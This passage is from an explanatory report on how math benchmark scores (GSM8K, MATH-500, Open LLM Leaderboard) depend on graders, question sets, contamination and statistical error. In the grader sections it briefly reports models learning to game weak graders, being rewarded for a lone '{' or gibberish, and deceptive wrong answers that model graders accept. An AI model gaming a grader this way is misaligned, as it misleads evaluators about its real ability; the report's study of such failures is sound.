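| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, reading the answer from the box added 59.60 points. The comparison rule stayed the same, so this gain came entirely from extraction. Math-Verify added another 18.20 points, which the researchers attribute to its recognising equivalent expressions. The responses that only Math-Verify accepted included 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8, and `\frac{1}{2}(p - q)` for `\frac{p-q}{2}`.

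Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, so equivalence checking may not explain all of the 18.20 points. The AIME results support the researchers' account, though. Switching to Math-Verify added only 2.50 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME, where the answers are always whole numbers and so vary little in notation.

The scorer also determines which model looks better on MATH-500. Qwen3-14B leads by 16.5 points when only the "Answer:" line counts. Qwen3-8B leads by 6.4 points when the string matcher also accepts boxed answers, and by 1.8 with Math-Verify. Qwen3-14B's 16.5-point lead shows only that it followed the requested format more often, or used notation the scorer could match.

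### When training changes the answer format

The researchers used the same scorers to test both models after 100 steps of CRISP. The method trains a model to imitate its own answers to a prompt that asks it to be concise. The model learned to write less, but it also copied the concise style, which uses less LaTeX and often gives the answer on an "Answer:" line without a box. The MATH-500 scores changed as follows:

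| Model | Scorer | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Answer:" line, strings | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Line or box, strings | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Answer:" line, strings | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | Line or box, strings | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | Math-Verify | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.53 |

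The training appeared to improve the models' mathematics when either string matcher graded the answers, but to harm it when Math-Verify did. Much of the drop under Math-Verify was also due to format. With its default settings, Math-Verify extracted only numbers and simple arithmetic outside a box or other LaTeX, so it missed answers such as "Evelyn" or "north" on an "Answer:" line.

The researchers therefore ran Math-Verify a second time on the text of that line and counted a response as correct if either attempt succeeded. This added 3.2 points for the trained Qwen3-8B, 5.5 for the trained Qwen3-14B and at most 0.73 for the original models. With this scorer, the trained Qwen3-8B scores less than one point below the original, and the trained Qwen3-14B scores between one and two points above its original. The scorer is slightly lenient, because a response with two different answers gets credit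 if either is right, but it treats the old and new formats much more equally than the other scorers do.

The risk is greatest when a paper copies its baseline from elsewhere. Comparing the original Qwen3-8B's 78.15%, scored by string matching, with the trained model's 93.00%, scored by Math-Verify, would suggest a gain of almost 15 points when accuracy had barely changed. Using one scorer for both models avoids this error, but the table shows that even a shared scorer can favour one format, so evaluators also need to read a sample of each model's rejected answers.

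Reinforcement learning makes such format changes likely, because a model earns rewards only for answers that the training grader can parse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors, including one in which models learned to add `\boxed{}` so that Math-Verify would accept their answers. Researchers who use the same grader for training and testing will count such a change as part of the model's improvement.

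### How often graders are wrong

A grader can err by rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) or accepting a wrong one (a false positive). Its recall is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Huang and colleagues measured both on questions from several training sets, including MATH and the harder Skywork-OR1. They collected responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, and used GPT-4o to label each answer as correct or incorrect. On a sample of MATH answers, these labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators. The table gives results for some of the graders:

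| Grader | Precision, MATH | Recall, MATH | Recall, Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 100% | 92% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math, symbolic | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| Math-Verify, symbolic | 99.9% | 95.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a model grader | 99.7% | 95.4% | 88.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a model grader | 99.1% | 78.0% | 72.1% |
| xVerify-3B, a model trained to grade | 99.7% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
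| Math-Verify, then xVerify-3B for rejected answers | 99.7% | 99.6% | 95.8% |

When these rule-based graders accept an answer, it is almost certainly correct, but on MATH they reject 5% to 8% of the correct ones. The combination in the last row recovers most of these with little loss of precision. Using a language model as the grader doesn't always improve on rules. The small R1 distillation rejected more than a fifth of the correct MATH answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes overthink easy comparisons.

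If true accuracy is 90%, a grader with 95% recall gives a score of about 85.5%, and one with 92% recall gives 82.8%. The difference between a string matcher and a symbolic grader is therefore about three points in this example, compared with 18 in the Qwen3 rescoring. The string matcher in that post must have been much weaker, or else extraction also contributed to the gap. In either case, readers can't add 18 points to a string-matched score as a standard correction.

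The share of rejected answers that are correct is often much larger than the share of correct answers that are rejected. Suppose a model gives 870 correct and 130 wrong answers, and a grader rejects 5% of the correct ones and all the wrong ones. It rejects about 174 answers, a quarter of which are correct. The share for MATH in Huang and colleagues' data is roughly the same. Gupta and Joshi cite the TinyV project's audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. That doesn't mean the grader rejected 38.5% of all correct answers.

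If a is a model's true accuracy, f₋ is the false-negative rate and f₊ is the false-positive rate, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = a(1-f_-) + (1-a)f_+$$

Gupta and Joshi report rates for two graders on MATH-500 from one of the studies they review. A rule-based grader had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The formula shows what these graders would do to two models with true accuracies of 50% and 90%:

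| Grader | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 90% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50.0% | 90.0% | 40.0 |
| Rule-based | 44.8% | 80.6% | 35.8 |
| Language model | 58.7% | 78.8% | 20.1 |

The language-model grader scores the weaker model too high and the stronger one too low, which halves the gap between them. Its false-positive rate is also much higher than the precision figures from Huang and colleagues suggest for their model graders. A paper that only mentions "an LLM judge" could have used a grader as good as the best of these or as bad as this one.

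The calculation assumes that a grader makes errors at the same rate for every model, but in practice the rate varies. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify had lower recall on the two R1 distillations they tested than on weaker models that wrote shorter solutions. They attribute the lower recall to answers to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve. A rule-based grader may therefore understate the advantage of a strong reasoning model.

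Some model graders also accept text that is plainly not an answer. Huang and colleagues tested a range of graders on wrong answers written in 13 deceptive styles. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted it 77.9% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. An ordinary model is unlikely to produce such deceptive answers by chance during a benchmark run, but a model trained with a weak grader can learn to. In one of the paper's training runs, a model came to be rewarded for a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The same grader would have given that model a high score on a test.

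### Versions and settings of Math-Verify

Reproducing a score requires knowing the grader's settings as well as its name, because the same software can grade an answer differently under different settings. Two papers from 2026 report different results on whether Math-Verify treats `\dfrac{1}{4}` and `\frac{1}{4}`, which both display as one quarter, as equal. Munjal and colleagues show a case in which it rejected the match. Xin tested 4,146 pairs of this kind with the default LaTeX setting, and Math-Verify accepted all of them.

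Xin's results suggest an explanation. Math-Verify rejected 93.8% of the same pairs, including `\dfrac{1}{2}` for `\frac{1}{2}`, when it was set to read only plain expressions such as 1/4, a setting not designed for LaTeX fractions. Munjal and colleagues don't state their setting or version, so they may have used this setting or passed the answer to Math-Verify in a form that it didn't recognise as LaTeX.

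A difference in Math-Verify versions could also explain the disagreement. Xin used version 0.9.0, which followed 0.8.0 and came out on January 10, 2026, according to the package's release feed on PyPI, *recent updates for math-verify* (2026). Munjal and colleagues published their paper the same month, so they probably ran their tests on an earlier release. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* also mentions that details of Math-Verify changed between the versions Skywork's developers tried. Only a rerun in both versions could show whether the version or the setting caused the disagreement.

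Xin's wider audit tested four grader configurations on thousands of reference answers rewritten without changing their meaning. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% with its default setting and 53.8% with its plain setting, and the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the answer pairs. A string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project accepted 95.2%. Most of Math-Verify's errors came from spaces and punctuation. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

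These percentages don't show that string matching is better for scoring models. About half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, which a string normaliser handles well. Xin also counted a grader's errors only on the kinds of answer it was meant to handle, so the normaliser wasn't penalised for rejecting every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. Real models don't produce these variations in the same proportions, and they usually put a full stop outside the box. The audit is better evidence of which answers a grader will miss than of how many points a model will lose.

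Munjal and colleagues show how much the grader can matter on real responses. They scored the same MATH-500 responses with a standard rule-based grader and with Math-Verify, again using pass@20:

| Instruction-tuned model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.8% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.2% | 89.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 94.2% | 88.6% |

Switching from the standard grader to Math-Verify raised Qwen3-14B's score by 6.4 points and lowered Kimi-K2's by 5.6, which reduced the gap between them from 16.2 points to 4.2. It also changed the apparent effect of instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version with the standard grader, but only 0.8 below with Math-Verify. Kimi-K2's instruction-tuned version was 0.4 points ahead of its base version with one grader and 0.4 behind with the other.

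### Regrading the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard tested open models on the same benchmarks, so its scores should have been more comparable than those from separate papers. One benchmark used the 1,324 hardest questions in the MATH test set. Its worked examples ended with the fixed sentence from the Minerva prompt, and the grader could extract an answer only if the model ended its response in the same way.

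Users noticed that some strong models had implausibly low scores. In *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM*, invalid-access (2024) noted that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked why Qwen's instruction-tuned model did so much worse than its base version. The leaderboard's staff replied that these instruction-tuned models didn't follow the format of the examples.

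In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's math grader with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at every stage of the old process. The old grader found no answer in "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars", couldn't interpret an interval or a matrix, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

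The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. But scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually box their answers. In algebra, the average gain was 8.27 points, and a few models gained nearly 90 points on an algebra subset. The top 20 for mathematics changed almost completely. Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, and models derived from Qwen filled nearly all the places just below them.

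In the leaderboard's overall ranking, which also included other tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more. The ranking had been badly wrong even though Hugging Face tested every model on the same questions with the same grader, because that grader suited some models' answer formats much better than others'.

How to grade an answer in the wrong format depends partly on what the test should measure. Peter and colleagues write that an evaluator can treat a failure to follow the requested format as the model's error, which is reasonable if other software has to read the answers. Hugging Face argues that the old rule was a problem for anyone who wanted to know how good a model was at mathematics. Readers could not separate mathematical ability from the ability to follow the format in the old scores.

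Even the corrected scores were hard to reproduce. In a forum thread, *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran AceMath-1.5B-Instruct through the public version of EleutherAI's evaluation harness but could not derive the leaderboard score from the results for the seven subjects, which work out to about 29.6% overall. The output lists four worked examples per question, while Hugging Face describes five. The user's command also didn't turn on the model's chat template, which may have lowered the score.

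## Which questions are counted, and whether the model has seen them

Papers that report scores on the same benchmark can use different questions. "MATH" may mean 5,000 questions, 500, or only the hardest 1,324, and one small model's score differed by about eight points between two subsets. About one in eleven GSM8K test questions is ambiguous or has a wrong reference answer. Many models have also been trained on questions from these benchmarks or on close copies. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, some open models scored up to eight points lower on them than on the originals, while the strongest models scored about the same on both.

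### The question sets called MATH

MATH has 7,500 training questions and 5,000 test questions. The MATH-500 subset comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They were training a model to judge each step of a solution and worried that it would overfit the 7,500 training questions, learning their peculiarities instead of a general skill. They therefore moved 4,500 test questions into the training data and kept the other 500, chosen at random, for testing.

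*SWI* (2025), a paper on having models state their intentions as they reason, calls MATH-500 representative of the full MATH test set in subject and difficulty. Level 5, the hardest level, makes up nearly the same share of both sets, with 134 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 (26.8%) and 1,324 of the 5,000 in the full set (26.5%).

A model trained on Lightman and colleagues' enlarged training set has seen 90% of the original test set, so only its MATH-500 score is a fair test. Vals AI's similarly named MATH 500 is a separate sample and may not be a fair test of such a model. If Vals AI drew it at random from the test set, about 450 of its questions are among the 4,500 that Lightman and colleagues used for training.

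Level 5 subsets produce much lower scores. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions in levels 1 to 4 correctly and 60% of those in level 5. With the same grading, it scores 85.7% on the full test set and 60% on the level 5 subset.

In Fan's results, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 51.5% on MATH-500 and 43.6% on the m300 subset at temperature 0.6. The gap was also about eight points at temperature 1 and with a vote, so m300 is probably the harder set for this model. A reader who saw these scores in two separate papers, both labelled MATH, could easily mistake the gap for a difference between models.

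The copyright takedown closed one copy of MATH on Hugging Face, but evaluators can still run the benchmark from other copies there, including the one with the polar-coordinates question. A paper that cites only the closed copy is harder to reproduce, because the reader has to find another copy and check that its questions and reference answers are the same.

### Faulty questions and GSM8K-Platinum

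Some GSM8K questions have no single right answer, but a grader accepts only one. In one question, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The solver must find how many cows are in eight of the stalls. The answer is 176 if the new cows are divided among twenty stalls (2 each) and 192 if they are divided among ten (4 each).

Several checks put the share of faulty questions at around 2%, close to Cobbe and colleagues' original estimate. *KisMATH* (2025) randomly sampled 1,000 test questions and examined those where the answer from OpenAI's o3 differed from the reference answer. Nine were ambiguous and 11 had wrong reference answers.

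*VeRA* (2026) used a more indirect method, counting the questions that two strong models both missed. With one response per question on the full test set, GPT-5 scored 96.66% (44 wrong answers) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.12% (38 wrong answers). Both models missed 28 of the same questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared only about one. Some of the overlap may come from hard questions, but rewriting the questions reduced it from 28 to 10, so faulty wording or labels probably caused much of it. If all 28 were faulty, dropping them would raise the scores to 98.8% and 99.2%.

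A stricter check found many more flaws. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised parts of fifteen older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected each one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers to sound questions and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

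One group checked 300 GSM8K questions, removed 26 and relabelled one, or 9% in total. The introduction to their paper gives 5%, which doesn't match these counts. The group then checked the whole test set and released a revised version, GSM8K-Platinum, in March 2025. They flagged 219 of the 1,319 questions, removed 110, corrected the answers to 10 and kept the other 99 unchanged. The revised set has 1,209 questions.

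The estimates of 2% and 9% differ mainly because the two checks used different criteria. The *KisMATH* check caught a question only if o3 disagreed with the reference answer, while the platinum check removed ambiguous questions even if most models had picked the intended reading. A model can therefore score 97% on a test with 9% faulty questions, because it often gives the answer the question's writer intended.

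Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended thinking, and Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 errors on the original GSM8K test set (96.6%). On the revised set, GSM8K-Platinum, Claude made 2 errors (99.8%) and Llama made 17 (98.6%). Almost all of Claude's original errors, but only about 28 of Llama's, were on questions that the revision removed or relabelled, so Llama must have matched the reference answer on more of the faulty questions. It may have been better at guessing the intended reading, or more familiar with GSM8K.

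The method is biased because the reviewers looked only at questions that some model got wrong. They could remove a borderline question from that group but not a similar one that every model got right. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are a lower limit for this reason. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) later found invalid GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. It flagged questions using a statistic that measures how closely models' results on one question track their results on others, and an expert in mathematics assessment reviewed the flagged GSM8K questions. Across the benchmarks in the study, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws.

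GSM8K-Platinum scores are not directly comparable to GSM8K scores. Claude scored 3.2 points higher on the revised set than on the original, and Llama scored 2.0 points higher. A paper that tests its own model on one version and copies its baselines from the other would misstate the gap between the models by a similar amount.

### Training questions, variants and test questions

A model can be exposed to a benchmark in three ways, only one of which breaks the rules of the test. The first is training on the official training questions, as Cobbe and colleagues intended for GSM8K. The test questions are separate, so the score still measures performance on new questions, though they are of a type the model was trained on.

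OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) discloses that OpenAI mixed part of the GSM8K and MATH training sets into the model's training data. The report therefore places GPT-4's GSM8K score of 92.0% between a true few-shot result and the result of training for that benchmark. The prompt had five worked examples, so a table would normally list the score as "5-shot", which is accurate but could suggest that the model had seen only five such questions.

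The second kind of exposure is training on synthetic variants. Developers use a language model to reword a benchmark's training questions, change the numbers or write similar ones, turning a few thousand questions into hundreds of thousands. This is also legitimate, but variants made from test questions leak the test set. For example, the robe question could become a question about a cape that takes 6 yards of red silk and half that much gold silk. A model trained on the cape question would have learned the method for the robe question, but a filter that searches training data for long runs of words from the test set could easily miss the cape question.

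Contamination, the third kind, means that test questions or close copies are in the training data. It can happen by accident, because developers collect much of their data from the web, where both test sets have been public since 2021. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of closed models or most open ones, so they have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

### GSM1k

One way to look for contamination is to write a new test as similar to the old one as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and spent about $180,000 on human annotators, who wrote the questions without help from language models.

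To build GSM1k, the researchers showed each annotator three GSM8K questions and asked for a new one that needed a set number of steps. Other annotators then solved the new question without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 initial questions, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The researchers selected 1,205 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. They kept the test private at first, apart from 50 examples, so that it would not leak into training data too.

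People could hardly tell questions in the new test, GSM1k, from those in GSM8K. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k question out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A separate group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions or 4.36 GSM1k questions in 15 minutes, so GSM1k is no harder and may be slightly easier.

The researchers ran both tests with five worked examples from the GSM8K training set, and then again with the eight examples from Wei and colleagues. The table shows some of the results. A positive drop means the model did worse on the new questions.

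| Model | GSM8K, five examples | GSM1k, five examples | Drop in points, five examples | Drop in points, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
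| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Zhang and colleagues rely mostly on patterns within model families, because a single model's drop can be due to chance. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops could solve many new problems, and Phi-2 still got about half of GSM1k right.

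GSM1k imitates GSM8K so closely that practice on GSM8K-style questions should help equally with both. A drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k can therefore indicate familiarity with the particular test questions, but not how much practice on that type of question raised a model's score. So GPT-4's result doesn't rule out an effect from training on the official training questions.

The last row of the table shows how the prompt can hide a drop. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, so it probably failed most questions with the first prompt because it didn't give an answer in the expected format. Those failures affected both tests and hid any difference between them. With the second prompt, the model had one of the largest drops in the study. The drops for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-medium also changed by four or five points between prompts,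 so subtracting a model's GSM1k drop from its GSM8K score in another paper would not reliably correct that score.

To test whether memorised questions caused the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Contamination therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern. The Llemma models assigned the test text a high probability and had almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data.

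Math-Shepherd was an exception in the other direction. Its score dropped a lot, but it assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers trained a reward model, which scores solutions during reinforcement learning, on synthetic data, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this data leaked information about GSM8K's solutions. Developers can also overfit a test they never train on by repeatedly choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

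### GSM-Symbolic and the size of its numbers

Writing 1,205 new questions by hand is expensive. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 existing GSM8K test questions into templates whose names and numbers can be changed, and generated 50 variants of each. The solution steps stay the same, so a model that solved the original by reasoning should also be able to solve the variants.

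The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models with eight worked examples and greedy decoding. For 21 of the models, the score on the 100 original questions was clearly above the centre of the scores on the 50 sets of variants. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation for the drop, and also argued that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

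Other researchers disputed both the size of the drop and its cause. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) tested whether the differences in the published scores were statistically significant. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. When they compared smaller groups of unrelated models, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

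Ivanova and colleagues also found that the variants could be harder than the originals. One GSM8K question involves 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can never generate the original question. Larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely even if the model sets up the problem correctly. From tests of simple addition, they estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's by 0.8 points. Phi-3.5-mini's overall drop on GSM-Symbolic was 5.9 points, but one template isn't enough to determine how much of that came from arithmetic.

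In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) extracted the whole numbers from all the questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones in Mirzadeh and colleagues' variants. This contradicts Mirzadeh and colleagues' statement that their number ranges closely matched those in GSM8K.

They also reran 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. This matters because 50 variants of one question provide much less information than 50 unrelated questions. Eight models had a significant change in accuracy, but only four of them still did after the researchers adjusted for the size of the numbers. With 20 models and the usual 5% threshold, about one would show a significant change by chance even if no model's accuracy had really changed.

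For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for Python code instead of written arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the drop has several causes. Phi-2, for instance, seems to have trouble with arithmetic, but the only explanation they found for the results of Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B was learned patterns. The rerun covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about current leading models.

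The nine models tested by Singh and colleagues also showed a modest average drop from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic, of 2.5 points with eight examples and 3.6 points without examples. A drop of that size could come from contamination, larger numbers in the questions or both, so it doesn't directly measure how much familiar questions raise a GSM8K score.

The most striking result in the original paper came from another set of variants, GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that should not affect the answer. One question about picking kiwis mentions that five were smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the largest drop for any model was about 65 points.

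*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers used Opus to write new clauses. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant, and on questions with those clauses the drop was at most two points. With all the clauses, GPT-4o's drop was similar to the original. This suggests that ambiguous questions caused much of the effect. But the filter may also have made the test too easy, because a clause that one language model classifies as irrelevant is less likely to mislead another.

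### Completing MATH-500 questions from memory

A more direct test for contamination is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can produce the rest. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* after Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about 21 points even when the rewards were random.

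Wu and colleagues gave the same Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the remaining 40% exactly for 54.6% of the questions and gave the correct final answer to 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The missing text usually contains information needed for the solution, so a model can rarely get the answer by reasoning from the first part alone. The Qwen model completed none of the questions in a set released after Qwen2.5.

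This is strong evidence that many MATH-500 questions were in the model's training data. Qwen's developers may not have put them there deliberately, since the questions and solutions are widely available online. The evidence also doesn't show how much lower the model would score without that exposure, because it could probably have solved some of the memorised questions anyway.

Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gains from random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math's use of Python-like code in its reasoning. The model often writes such code, and its answers are more accurate when it does. Training made it write code more often, even with random rewards. Wu and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation by generating new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards did not. The two explanations are compatible,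 because training could make a model more likely both to write code and to recall solutions it has seen.

A difference in MATH-500 scores between a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama model may partly reflect how much of the test each one had seen. Two models trained from the same Qwen base share that exposure, so comparing them is fairer. Even then, a model may score higher after training because it has become better at recalling MATH-500, and only a test on newer questions could rule that out.

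## How large a difference must be to mean something

Part of any gap between two models' scores is due to chance, even on the same questions under the same protocol, because the scores depend on which questions happen to be in the test and which answers the models happen to sample. When only the overall scores are available, a gap of less than about 2.3 points between two models near 90% on GSM8K could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question typically lowers that threshold to about 1.6 points. Neither threshold accounts for differences in protocol, whose effects can be much larger and don't shrink as the test grows.

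### Chance in the questions and chance in the answers

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score estimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The score can be too high because the draw happened to include many easy questions or the model happened to sample good answers.

If x is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is

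$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

Here n is the number of questions, K is the number of answers per question, and x is the chance of success on a question. Var(x) measures how much that chance varies between questions, and E[x(1−x)] is the average randomness of a single answer. Adding questions reduces both parts, while repeated runs increase K and so reduce only the part that comes from the answers.

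The three questions in the earlier example had chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A 500-question test with roughly equal numbers of each kind would have these uncertainties, in percentage points:

| Answers per question | From the questions | From the answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.95 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

The total is the square root of the sum of the two parts' squares, so the parts themselves don't add up to it. Going from one answer to four lowers the total a great deal, but going beyond 16 lowers it only a little more, because no number of reruns can bring it below 0.92.

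Some papers run a test several times and report the spread of the scores as the error bar. That spread measures only how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers this sufficient only when the specific questions are what matters, as in a driving test whose questions are public. Few people care about the particular questions in GSM8K, so the error bar on a GSM8K score also needs to cover the choice of questions.

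Greedy decoding doesn't avoid the problem. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one sampled answer per question, the variance before dividing by the number of questions is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling the answers. At temperature 0, each answer is either certainly right or certainly wrong, so the variance between questions alone rises to 1/4. The greedy score is then no more precise than the score from a single sampled run, and averaging repeated runs can't improve it. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier.

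### Standard errors on GSM8K and MATH

With one answer per question, the two parts always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's overall accuracy. This gives a simple formula for the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 90% on the 1,319 GSM8K questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1319), or 0.83 points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the error bar is plus or minus 1.6 points.

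A gap between two models contains the errors of both scores. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is about 1.41 times that of one score when the two are similar. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if two equally good models would show one that large less than 5% of the time. It must then exceed 1.96 times its standard error:

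| Test | Accuracy | Standard error | Gap needed | In questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 questions | 90% | 0.83 | 2.3 points | about 30 |
| Full MATH, 5,000 questions | 50% | 0.71 | 2.0 points | about 98 |
| MATH-500, 500 questions | 90% | 1.34 | 3.7 points | about 19 |

These calculations assume that chance errors follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals for smaller ones. A Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy for which the observed score would not be surprising.

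For a 90% score on GSM8K, the normal and Wilson intervals are nearly the same, at 88.4% to 91.6% and 88.3% to 91.5%. The normal interval is unreliable near 100%. A model with no errors gets a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain, and with one to three errors the upper end of the interval exceeds 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made two errors on the 1,209 questions of GSM8K-Platinum, which gives a normal interval of 99.6% to 100.1% and a Wilson interval of 99.4% to 99.95%.

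The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated, which is wrong when some are variants of the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 questions from GSM-Symbolic and scored a small Qwen model on them. When the questions came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When they came from only ten templates, with ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value only 51% of the time.

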